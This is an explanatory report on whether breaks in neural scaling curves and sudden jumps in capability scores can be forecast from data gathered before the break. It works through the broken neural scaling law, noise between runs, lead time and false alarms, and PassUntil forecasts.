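# Predicting breaks in neural scaling curves from data before the break

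## What is a break in a scaling curve, and what counts as predicting one?

A neural scaling curve plots a neural network's performance against the size of the network, the amount of training data, the computation spent, or the number of training steps. Many of these curves follow a simple rule over long stretches, which developers use to estimate how a larger model will perform before paying to train it. Sometimes, though, the slope of the curve changes. An estimate that extends the old slope will then be wrong, and the error grows the further the estimate goes past the change. Whether anyone can locate the change beforehand depends on which curve it is in, what else could have bent that curve, and how early the prediction is needed.

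### Loss and power laws

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step of training, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Test loss is the loss on text held back from training. A test score is a coarser measure, typically the share of questions a model answers correctly. The seed is the random starting point of a run, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

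A power law has the form y = b·x^(−c). Each tenfold increase in x divides y by the same factor. Taking logarithms gives log y = log b − c·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −c. In the invented numbers below, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, so c is about 0.301. The last two columns add a constant of 2 to every loss.

| Parameters (millions) | Loss, pure power law | Its logarithm (base 10) | Loss with a floor of 2 | Its logarithm (base 10) |
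|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.903 | 10 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.602 | 6 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.301 | 4 | 0.602 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.000 | 3 | 0.477 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | −0.301 | 2.5 | 0.398 |

For the pure power law, the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.301 from each row to the next. The horizontal steps are also equal, so the points lie on a straight line. With the floor, the drops shrink from 0.222 to 0.079, so the line bends.

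Real loss curves look more like the version with a floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, find that a power law plus a constant fits test loss well over several orders of magnitude. The constant is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however large the model or dataset becomes. Earlier work often left it out. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), for example, fitted straight lines to log loss against log size. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, dropping the constant nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

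### Three kinds of curve

People apply the name "scaling curve" to three different plots, and a break in one need not appear in another.

In a comparison by scale, researchers train a series of models of increasing size and plot the final loss of each against its parameter count, data or compute. Strictly, each point should be the best loss attainable at that size, because a badly tuned model has a higher loss for reasons unrelated to scale. Training each model is expensive, so there are few points. The published results for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cover eight sizes. Researchers with enough money can add points later by training a model between two existing sizes, or repeat a run with a new seed.

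A training curve plots one model's loss at each step, or its score at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. A single training run can provide many points. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a training report on a family of open language models, ran for 450,000 steps. But the points depend on one another, because each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one.

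The frontier curve plots the best result that any available model had reached by each calendar date. Successive points come from different companies with different designs and budgets, and researchers can't rerun the curve with another random seed. Because the horizontal axis measures time rather than a particular resource, a bend might come from a surge of investment or a new training method as easily as from the way networks respond to scale.

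The same models can show a break when loss is plotted against training steps but not when final loss is plotted against model size. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained six language models of 14 to 472 million parameters and also examined two larger public ones. In all eight, the loss fell quickly at first, then its decline slowed abruptly somewhere between steps 3,700 and 6,000. On logarithmic axes, each training curve is close to two straight lines that meet at a corner. The final losses of the six models, from smallest to largest, are 3.88, 3.40, 3.15, 2.99, 2.87 and 2.80, so they level off gradually, without a corner.

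### What a break is, and what only looks like one

A break is a lasting change in the slope of a curve on its stated axes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formula that joins power-law segments with smooth breaks, each with a position, a change in slope and a sharpness. A sharper break has a smaller value of the parameter f, and its slope changes over a narrower range of x. The formula implies that about four-fifths of the change in slope takes place while x grows by a factor of 10^(2f). That factor is about 1.6 when f = 0.1 and 100 when f = 1, which is so wide that the break hardly has a location.

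Chance variation between runs can look like a small break. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in final loss across five trainings of a 50-million-parameter model that differed only in seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports about 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on much less text. A point 0.01 off the line would be nearly four standard deviations out for the 50-million model but little more than one for the 300-million model, so telling a kink from chance variation requires measuring the noise in the same setup. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty runs over five model sizes and found that training was highly consistent overall, with some outlier runs. If a scaling study trains only one seed per size, an outlier at the largest size would look just like the start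 of a break.

Test scores are noisier than losses. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times on the same mathematics tests, using different random seeds to generate answers. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. On a 30-question test, one more correct answer adds about 3 points. This noise comes from the evaluation and adds to any noise from training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) identifies another source, which is that scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, and reduces it by averaging scores over the last few checkpoints before comparing seeds.

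A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss that later subsides. Half of the spikes that *K2-Horizon* counts in the first phase of its largest run lasted four steps or fewer. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps, from wide ones, which persist and can disrupt training. In one wide spike in the K2-Horizon run, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still above its baseline more than 400 steps later, when training restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The spike did not recur when training repeated those steps. A spike differs from a break because the loss returns to its earlier trend, which an observer can confirm only by waiting.

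Measures also have limits. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, and no model can exceed 100%. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many scaling curves start flat, close to their initial performance, and only gradually begin to follow a power law. The 2022 formula treats the end of that flat stretch as a break like any other. It is more cautious to attribute the bend to the measure until other evidence ties it to the network, because a score stuck at chance may not register improvements that are already under way. The argument over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale, is largely about whether such bends come from the measure or the network.

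The table above shows another kind of bend. A single formula, 2 + 8·x^(−0.301), generates every row of the column with the floor, and nothing about the process changes between rows. But Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, show that the sum of two power-law terms is algebraically equivalent to a curve with one break. The formula is such a sum, because a constant is a power law with exponent zero. The apparent break falls where the two terms are equal, which in the table is at 100 million parameters, where each contributes 2. An analyst who fitted a broken power law with no separate constant would report a break there.

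Subtracting the floor before plotting straightens the line. But Barkeshli and colleagues point out that this requires an extremely accurate estimate of the floor, especially at the far end of the curve, where little loss remains above it. A second check is how sharp the bend is. The exponent alone determines how fast a curve bends toward a constant floor, and for any exponent below 1, most of the bend spans at least a hundredfold range of x (more than a millionfold in the table). A corner much narrower than a hundredfold range needs some other explanation. Mircea and colleagues still found a corner after subtracting a fitted floor, which is some evidence that the slowdown they measured is not just the curve approaching its floor.

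### Forecast, nowcast, retrospective detection

A forecast identifies a break before it occurs, a nowcast identifies it while it is occurring, and retrospective detection identifies it afterwards. The slowdown at steps 3,700 to 6,000 is a retrospective finding, because it came from fitting a formula to whole loss curves. So is the end of the power law in the 2020 paper on the data manifold, which in most cases was visible by eye once the points were plotted.

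In a hypothetical training run of 20,000 steps, the software logs the loss every 100 steps, and the slope changes at step 6,000. One method raises an alarm at step 5,000, so its lead time, the distance between the alarm and the break, is 1,000 steps. Another method, using only the loss, detects the break at step 6,400. It has no lead time, and its detection delay is four observations. After the run ends, an analyst fits two line segments and places the break at step 6,000. This may well be the most accurate estimate of the three, but it comes too late to help steer that run.

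The alarm doesn't yet show that the method can predict breaks, because a rule that raises an alarm at step 5,000 in every run would have given the same 1,000 steps of warning. Testing both on runs without a break would show the difference. If the method raises an alarm in two out of ten such runs, its false alarm rate is 20%, compared with 100% for the fixed rule. An alarm without a predicted step for the break is also a weaker claim than a forecast that the break will fall between steps 5,800 and 6,300, because a break outside that range would refute the forecast.

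When models are compared by scale, each observation of delay is one more trained model. If each model is ten times larger than the last, a delay of two observations means scale grows a hundredfold before anyone detects the break.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) illustrates why lead time should be scored separately from correlation. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in seed and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying. One rule used a pattern inside the network, and the other used training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. Both ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977 between alarm time and event time. The internal rule's alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, while the loss rule's came 50 steps before, which Howe calls "a nowcast, not a forecast". This is a single-author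 preprint about tiny models, so the size of the lead may not carry over to larger ones, but the case for scoring lead time separately does not depend on that size.

A detector can also gain lead time by raising more false alarms. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. Their most sensitive alarm caught all five test runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but it also sounded in 11 of the 12 that did not. That lead means little without the false alarm rate, because an alarm that sounds in almost every run is little better than one set to go off at a fixed step. A stricter rule caught four of the five with a lead of 1,068 steps and sounded in half of the 12 that did not grok. These rates are rough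 because there were so few runs.

### Stationarity, and the trace a break leaves

To recognise a change, a method needs some description of how the data behave when nothing has changed. Stationarity is the assumption that the process behind the data keeps the same statistical properties throughout, such as its average and spread. A training loss violates this assumption because it falls. A weaker version requires only that the errors around a trend keep the same properties, so the trend itself may fall. Structural break tests, which are statistical procedures for deciding whether a series has changed its behaviour, generally need one of these two assumptions.

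*K2-Horizon* uses both ideas. Its monitor returned the live run to a checkpoint whenever ten consecutive losses exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. These fixed thresholds suit data that stay at one level, and the team notes that it must reset them if the run's loss range shifts. To count spikes across whole runs, the team measured how far each loss lay above a rolling median, in units of the recent scatter. This measure allows for a falling level and for scatter that changes slowly, but it can miss a break because a rolling median follows a new slope as readily as the old one. Comparisons across scales can't safely assume constant scatter either, because *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports that the error in measured loss shrinks as models and their training data grow.

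Suppose two runs have identical losses up to step 5,900, but one breaks at step 6,000 and the other does not. A method that uses only those losses must make the same prediction for both runs, so it will be wrong about at least one. Data from before a break therefore help predict it only if they contain some sign of it, or if knowledge from elsewhere links them to it.

A smooth break starts to change the curve's slope well before the break itself. With f = 1, about 9% of the change in slope is already present when x is a tenth of the way to the break. With f = 0.1, which makes the break sharper, the share at that point is about one part in ten billion, and it reaches a tenth only when x is four-fifths of the way there. Caballero and colleagues accordingly concede in the 2022 paper that no current method can extrapolate a curve past a break that is sharp enough and far enough beyond the fitted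 points.

Knowledge from earlier training runs can predict a break better than the curve itself. Someone training a ninth model the way Mircea and colleagues trained theirs could expect, before training began, that its loss would start falling more slowly somewhere around steps 3,700 to 6,000. How far to trust that expectation depends on how closely the new run resembles the old ones. Of the two public models, the larger slowed down later than the smaller, against the general pattern, probably because its warm-up (the opening period in which the training algorithm gradually makes larger updates) lasted 5,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000.

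## Does the curve before a break show where the break will come?

The slope of a scaling curve starts to change before a smooth break. How much a forecaster can learn from this early change depends on how large it is relative to the noise and how many different breaks would have produced it. Working this out requires an explicit formula for a break. Caballero and colleagues' 2022 formula, the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), is suitable because they also tested how well it extrapolates and looked for the point at which it fails.

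### The formula and how to fit it

For a curve with n breaks, the formula that Caballero and colleagues proposed is

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · Π (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

Here y is the loss or score, x is the quantity that researchers scale up, and Π means that the brackets for breaks 1 to n multiply together. A curve with a single break has one bracket, so the subscripts can go:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

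The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and c0 is the exponent of the first segment. The break lies at x = d, c is the change in the exponent there, and f is the sharpness. When x is far below d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero and the bracket is close to 1, which leaves a floor plus an ordinary power law. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c), and the exponent becomes c0 + c. For example, with c0 = 0.3 and c = 0.5, a tenfold increase in x divides the part of the loss above the floor by 2 before the break and by 6.3 after it. A negative c slows the decline after the break, and if c0 + c is below zero, the loss rises.

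Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six unknowns and a curve with two has nine. Caballero and colleagues estimate them in two stages. A program first tries a grid of combinations and keeps the one with the smallest mean squared log error, which is the average squared difference between the logarithms of the measured and fitted values. The program adds 1 to every value before taking logarithms to avoid problems near zero. A standard curve-fitting routine then starts from that combination and adjusts the constants in small steps to reduce the error. The result can depend on the grid, and Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) warn in *Code Release for "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (BNSL) paper* that users may have to change its range and spacing to get a good fit.

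Mircea and colleagues used the one-break version to measure the slowdown in their training curves, but they had to alter the procedure to get stable fits. They set a to zero, fitted the logarithms directly, and replaced the grid with an initial guess that put the break near step 6,000. That is reasonable for measuring a break already in the data, but a forecaster has no such guess to start from.

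The number of breaks, n, also has to be chosen. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding back the few largest points available for fitting, trying several values of n on the rest, and keeping the value that best predicts the points held back. This is a sensible way to count the breaks that the data already cover. A sharp break beyond the last available point barely affects any of these points, so the comparison gives almost no evidence for including it.

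### What the extrapolation record covers

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on a public benchmark of scaling curves that plot error against training set size. They fitted it to results from the smaller training sets and predicted the error at the larger ones. The 72 vision curves come from networks that trained on up to 300 million images and then learned to classify new kinds of images from a few examples of each. The 20 language curves cover language modelling, translation and a varied collection of test questions. The formula was the most accurate on 69% of the vision curves (50 of 72) and 75% of the language curves (15 of 20). Its four competitors included a plain power law and a power law with a floor, and the best of them was the most accurate on 14% of the vision curves and 10% of the language curves.

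This is good evidence that the formula describes real curves, but weaker evidence that it can forecast breaks. Caballero and colleagues state that, unless they say otherwise, each of their plots covers the region around a single break, and that they found that break by fitting the smaller points. In most of these tests, then, the fitted data already came close to the break or went past it, leaving only the segment after the break to predict.

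Several of the formula's largest extrapolation errors came from two related networks on Caltech101, a set of everyday object pictures. With 10 or 25 examples per category, its error was between 0.149 and 0.213 in natural-log units, where 0.2 means a prediction is off by roughly a fifth. The plain power law's error was 0.083 to 0.135. Caballero and colleagues judge by eye that the poor extrapolations on Caltech101, and some on the language questions, occurred because the largest fitted point lay near or before a break. There were also too few points for the fitting routine to tell a break from noise. If they are right, the formula did worst in the situation a forecaster faces.

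A later comparison by another group is less favourable to BNSL overall. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* reports an average error of 0.0406 for BNSL on the image curves, barely below the 0.0415 for the strongest older formula. On 192 curves from large language models, BNSL had an error of 0.0998, against 0.0410 for that formula and 0.0732 for a plain power law. On curves that rise before falling again, however, BNSL roughly halved the error of the strongest older formula. A formula can be the most accurate on most tasks and still have a mediocre average if its errors on the rest are very large, and extra constants make large errors more likely.

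Some of the extrapolations in the 2022 paper extend far beyond the data they were fitted to. One uses OpenAI's published results to predict GPT-4's performance on held-out computer code from models trained with less than a hundred-thousandth of its compute. But a curve can be easy to extend a long way if it has no further sharp break. Predicting a change of slope is a different problem, and may be harder even when the change comes just after the last data point.

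A few cases are more relevant here because only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. One point can't fix the slope of a new segment, so the successful extrapolation must also have drawn on points before the break. If each point is a model of a different size, the detection delay is one model. The number of points also limits prediction. For GPT-3, Caballero and colleagues had eight model sizes, fitted seven and predicted the eighth. A one-break curve has six unknowns, so seven points leave very little data for checking the fit. They report accurate predictions for some tests but say that many others vary too much between training runs for seven points to be enough.

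### Four-digit addition

In the most direct test of how early the formula can work, Caballero and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. For each size, they averaged the test loss over more than 1,000 runs with different seeds. The loss hardly improved at first as examples were added, then dropped steeply.

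The table gives seven of the seventeen averages in the code release. The last column comes from the constants Caballero and colleagues use there to describe the curve, including d = 612.6 and f = 0.059.

| Training examples | Average test loss | Share of the slope change completed |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 2.054 | 0.04% |
| 448 | 2.038 | 0.5% |
| 512 | 2.005 | 5% |
| 576 | 1.863 | 26% |
| 640 | 1.506 | 68% |
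| 736 | 0.966 | 96% |
| 928 | 0.557 | 99.9% |

Caballero and colleagues report that they could extrapolate this curve accurately only when the fitted points reached at least 720 training examples. They put the break at around 415 examples, but the constant d in their code, which the formula defines as the position of the break, is about 613. The two figures seem to describe different stages of the break. At 415 examples, the decline is just starting to steepen, and the slope of the loss above its floor is about 14% steeper than at the start. At 613, the change of slope is half complete.

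On either figure, the extrapolation from real data did not forecast the break. About 94% of the change in slope had already taken place by 720 examples, so the formula was fitted to nearly all of the bend and extended the new segment from there.

Caballero and colleagues then repeated the test without noise. They replaced the measured losses with exact values calculated from the fitted formula, which is what infinitely many runs would give if the formula were true. The fit now succeeded with points up to about 415. They describe this as very close to the break, and it is very close to where they place the break. But it is only two-thirds of the way to d = 613, so on exact data the formula did forecast a break that was still some distance off. The script in the code release uses points up to 405, and according to a comment in it, the fit fails with points up to 390.

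The successful forecast relied on a very small signal. According to the constants in the script, the coming break lowers the loss at 405 examples by about 0.0005, from a level of 2.05. The real averages are much less precise, even though each covers 1,000 runs. Up to 480 examples, they differ from the fitted curve by as much as 0.002, four times the effect of the break at 405. That effect does not reach 0.002 until about 440 examples. The simulation also had exact values for every training-set size from 1 upwards, whereas the real experiment started at 144.

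This experiment is the basis for the concession that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break far beyond the fitted points. Caballero and colleagues also conclude from it that perfect extrapolation of a curve with sufficiently sharp breaks requires fitted points that extend far enough, however many runs are used for each point. They further conclude that if a sharp break lies well below the largest fitted point, the points before it are often useless for extrapolating the later segment, although the cases with a single point beyond the break are exceptions. Anyone hoping to learn about the next break from a long history of earlier ones may therefore find that much of that history has no bearing on the current segment.

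### How large is the trace of a coming break?

The formula allows a more general calculation. Set the floor a to zero, write s for (x/d)^(1/f), and take natural logarithms:

log y = log b − c0·log x − c·f·log(1 + s)

The first two terms are the original straight line. The last term, c·f·log(1 + s), is how far the curve has already fallen below that line. This gap is the only information about the coming break that the points before it contain.

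Suppose the exponent will increase by c = 0.5 and x has reached a tenth of the way to the break. With f = 1, s is 0.1 and the trace is 0.5 × log(1.1), or about 0.048, so the loss is already almost 5% below the old line. With f = 0.2, s is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the trace is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.00001, or one part in a million.

Averaging repeated runs can reduce noise, but slowly. The standard error of an average (its typical distance from the true value) equals the spread of single runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. If single runs vary by 1%, reducing the standard error to one part in a million at that one value of x takes (0.01 / 0.000001)² = 100 million runs. The table repeats the calculation for other values of f and for a point halfway to the break.

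| Sharpness f | Trace at x = d/10 | Runs needed | Trace at x = d/2 | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 16 | 5.6% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001% | 100 million | 0.31% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 5 parts in 10^12 | 4 × 10^18 | 0.005% | 42,000 |

These counts are only enough to reduce the noise to the size of the trace. A convincing detection would need the noise to be two or three times smaller than that, which takes four to nine times as many runs. Less noisy training, with a spread of 0.1% instead of 1%, would divide every large count by 100, but f = 0.2 at a tenth of the distance would still require a million runs.

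The counts also assume that the forecaster knows the old line exactly. In practice the forecaster has to fit it to the same points, and the fitted line tilts, which absorbs part of the trace. In the easy case of f = 1, with three exact measurements at d/1000, d/100 and d/10, the last one lies 4.8% below the true old line. But the best straight line fitted to all three misses none of them by more than 1.3%, so the remaining trace is about the same size as 1% noise.

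The middle rows of the table are probably the most useful in practice. A break with f = 0.2 leaves no usable trace at a tenth of the distance to the break, but at half the distance researchers could detect it with dozens of runs. They would then have a warning when the scale still had to double to reach the break. Dozens of runs take almost no compute for the tiny networks in the addition experiment. For a comparison of large language models, they would take many times as much compute as training the next model and measuring its loss.

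### Different breaks that leave the same trace

Detecting a trace is only part of the problem, since the forecaster also wants to know where the break lies. When s is small, log(1 + s) is almost equal to s, so the trace is approximately

c·f·d^(−1/f) · x^(1/f)

This is a power law in x. Its exponent, 1/f, gives the sharpness, and its height gives the combination c·d^(−1/f). The approximation doesn't separate c from d, so a large change of slope at a distant break leaves the same trace as a small change at a nearby one.

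With f = 1, for instance, a break at d with c = 0.5 looks almost the same beforehand as a break at 2d with c = 1. By x = d/10, the two curves have fallen below the old line by 0.0477 and 0.0488. The difference is about 0.1%, and with 1% noise it takes nearly 80 runs to reduce the standard error to that size. Yet the curves differ greatly after the breaks. At x = 10d, the loss is 30% of the old line's value for the break at d and 17% for the break at 2d.

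This ambiguity affects the forecast less when the break is sharper. For a trace of fixed height, d varies as c^f. Suppose a forecaster thinks that c could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1. With f = 1, that makes the position of the break uncertain by a factor of 10. With f = 0.2 the factor is only 1.6, and with f = 0.1 it is 1.3. Smooth breaks are therefore hard to place even though they are easy to notice in advance. A trace would place a sharp break more accurately, but there is almost no trace until the break is close.

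The floor can look like a break at which progress slows, and it can also hide a break at which progress speeds up. A nonzero floor a adds the term log(1 + (a/b)·x^(c0)) to the logarithm of the loss, and the upward bend from this term can partly cancel the slight downward bend that the coming break causes. A fit with the wrong floor will then misjudge the break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* describes the extreme case, a flat stretch that could belong either to a curve that has nearly reached its floor or to one that is about to drop sharply.

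The addition curve has this problem too. Its fitted floor is 0.414, but between 160 and 405 examples, the pre-break part of the fitted curve is almost indistinguishable from a pure power law with a floor of zero. If the two are matched at both ends of that range, they differ by only about 0.0001 in between, which is less than the trace of the break and far below the scatter of the measured averages. We can therefore tell very little from the points before the break about how low the loss will eventually go, and a forecaster who knew the position of the break would still be unsure how far the loss would drop.

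### Would infinitely many runs be enough?

Caballero and colleagues say that the limit on early extrapolation applies "even if one has infinitely many seeds". This accurately describes their simulation, but it is too strong as a claim about what the data contain.

Infinitely many runs would remove the noise and leave exact values. A curve of the BNSL form is an analytic function of x, and two different analytic functions can't agree along a whole stretch of the axis, however short. Exact values over any stretch before the break therefore determine the rest of the curve, including the position of the break, d, which is thus statistically identifiable in principle. The approximation that made c and d indistinguishable omits small terms in s², s³ and so on, which exact data would reveal.

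The failure at 390 examples must then come from the computation. Rounding is not a plausible cause, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits and the trace at 390 is still about 0.0003 in a loss of 2.05. The search for the constants is a more likely cause. Leaving the break out of the formula would raise the mean squared log error by only about 2 × 10^(−10), and small adjustments to the other constants would make that increase even smaller. A search that starts from a coarse grid can easily settle on the wrong constants when the right ones improve the fit so little. A more careful search, or arithmetic with more digits, ought to succeed from somewhat fewer points, although the code release does not include such an attempt.

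Rounding does hide the break further back on the curve. A tenth of the way to d, at about 61 examples, the addition break changes the curve by only a few parts in 10^18. Standard arithmetic can't store so small a difference in a number close to 2, so the "exact" values in the file would be the same with or without the break.

A more serious difficulty, which extra digits would not remove, is that someone with a real curve does not know n, the number of breaks. The script fits a formula with one break to data generated by a formula with one break, so even the forecast from 405 exact values depended on specifying in advance that there was exactly one break. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, the 2026 successor to the BNSL paper, Caballero and colleagues show that with enough breaks the formula can approximate any continuous curve over a bounded range as closely as one likes. A finite set of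 points can therefore never rule out another break beyond the last point, because a sharp enough break there would change the existing points too little to detect.

Both the formula and its fitting procedure thus push the forecaster towards assuming that the latest segment will continue. This may well be the best single guess when nothing else is known, but it should not count as evidence that no break is near.

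### Can the formula date the next break?

In an online discussion of the 2022 paper, one reader complained that the formula fits curves well enough but cannot predict when the next break will occur. Caballero agreed that it cannot when the f of the next break is small, but said that it can when f is large enough, though this requires a very large number of seeds.

The calculations above support his answer on sharp breaks, but his answer on smooth ones needs a qualification. With f = 1, a single run may be enough to notice that the curve is bending, but estimating where the break will come requires either far more runs or outside knowledge of how much the slope will change. Even then, the estimate is only for the middle of a change that spans a hundredfold increase in x. The reader's complaint seems largely right about the cases that would matter most to a developer, in which the curve bends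 abruptly and the runs before the bend are few and expensive.

One way around the problem is to look at several related curves together. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends the formula to more than one variable, such as model size N and training steps T. A break can then lie along a line where N^p · T^q equals a constant, with p and q estimated from the data. If the smaller models have already passed their breaks, the fitted values of p and q give the step at which a larger model should reach its own, even if its curve shows no sign of the break yet.

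Caballero and colleagues tried the extended formula on sparse parity, a task in which a network sees 40 binary digits and must learn whether the number of ones among 4 particular digits is odd or even. The loss doesn't visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. They averaged more than 100 runs for each point and extrapolated the results accurately, in one case to scales ten times larger in more than one variable at once. In a noiseless simulation of the task, accurate extrapolation again required some of the fitted points to be close enough to each break. With several variables, points from small models that reached the same break earlier also count as close. The forecast for a large model then depends on whether p and q stay the same as models grow, and results from small models don't establish that they will.

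## Can a jump in a capability score be predicted from smaller models?

Small models can help locate a large model's break only if their results show some sign of it. On many tests of ability, they appear to show none. The score stays flat as language models grow, with every answer wrong or accuracy no better than guessing, and then jumps at a larger size. Researchers have found several ways to get information from the models below the jump, and some of the forecasts are good. However, most of the jumps had already happened when the researchers set out to predict them.

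### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argued that nobody can therefore predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Their more specific criterion for few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a handful of worked examples, is quoted in *Emergence* (2025) and requires performance to be random up to a certain scale and well above random after it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

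Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps result from the choice of metric. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that discontinuous metrics such as accuracy and exact match produce the jumps, while the loss or the probability of each token improves smoothly across the same models.

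If a ten-token answer is marked correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the answer right with probability p^10. A per-token accuracy of 0.5 gives a score of 0.1%, 0.8 gives 10.7%, and 0.95 gives 59.9%. The score rises by about 11 points between the first two models and by 49 between the last two, even though the second gain in per-token accuracy is half as large. On a test of 200 such questions, the model at 0.5 would most likely score exactly zero.

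The addition scores fit this account quite well. Suppose every sum had a three-digit answer and the models got each digit right independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then mean per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy would rise by 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters between the first two models and by 44 between the last two, so the acceleration disappears. The assumption is crude and there are only three models, but a sudden change in the network isn't needed to explain these scores.

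Predicting the score still requires extrapolating the smooth curve of per-token accuracy, and all-or-nothing scoring magnifies any error. For a ten-token answer, a forecaster who expects a per-token accuracy of 0.93 when the true figure will be 0.95 predicts a score of 48% instead of 60%. If the per-token curve itself has a break ahead, switching to it will not reveal that break.

Some jumps also remain when the measure is continuous. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer and still found jumps on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. They add that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. A smooth curve of token probabilities is of little use to a developer who wants to know when a model will write working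 programs, unless the developer can reliably predict from it how often the programs will work.

### Sampling until an answer passes

A score of zero may only mean that the test was too short to register a low success rate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called PassUntil to measure such rates. A program draws random answers from the model and checks each one until r have passed. The estimated success rate is r divided by the number of answers drawn. In practice r is 1 or 2, and the program stops at around 100,000 answers if fewer than r have passed.

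Hu and colleagues then derived a formula for how this rate should grow. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, as in the ten-token example. If the loss on every token falls as a power law in model size N, with the same exponent and no floor, the success rate is

PU = exp(−c·N^(−α))

A plot of log(−log PU) against log N is then a straight line. In an invented case with α = 0.301, the exponent from the table of losses at the start of this report, each tenfold increase in N halves −log PU, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. Starting from 0.001%, the rate rises to 0.32%, 5.6%, 24% and 49%. On a short test, the score would be zero at the first size and probably zero at the second, and would then rise rapidly, even though one formula with no break generates all five values.

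To test the formula, the team trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the formula to results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of the largest. One version of the forecast fits a single curve to a whole test. The other fits a curve to each question and uses the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models almost never get right. The tests were HumanEval (short programming problems), Date Understanding (questions about calendar dates) and Emoji Movie (naming a film from a row of emojis).

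| Test and model series | Measured success rate at 2.4 billion | Error of whole-test forecast | Error of per-question forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors in the last two columns are relative to the measured rate. The 0.05% error quoted in the abstract is the smallest of the eight. Even the largest is small for a success rate that an ordinary test would barely detect, so there clearly is a trend below the level such a test can pick up. But the largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one down, or about 2.6 times the training compute, since each model's training text grew in proportion to its size. No measured rate is above 6%, so these forecasts stop before the steep part of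 the curve and don't show that the method can predict a jump.

The same paper contains evidence that the formula sometimes fails. Hu and colleagues applied PassUntil to eight tasks whose prompt examples follow deliberately unusual patterns. On five, the success rate grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

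All-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if an answer needs several steps, and each step's success rate follows the formula at its own pace, the success rate for the whole answer must improve at the formula's rate or fall further and further behind it, because overall success depends increasingly on the slowest-improving step. They suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation), each able to solve the task. If the circuit that works best in small models improves slowly and another improves quickly, the curve changes slope at the model size where the second overtakes the first.

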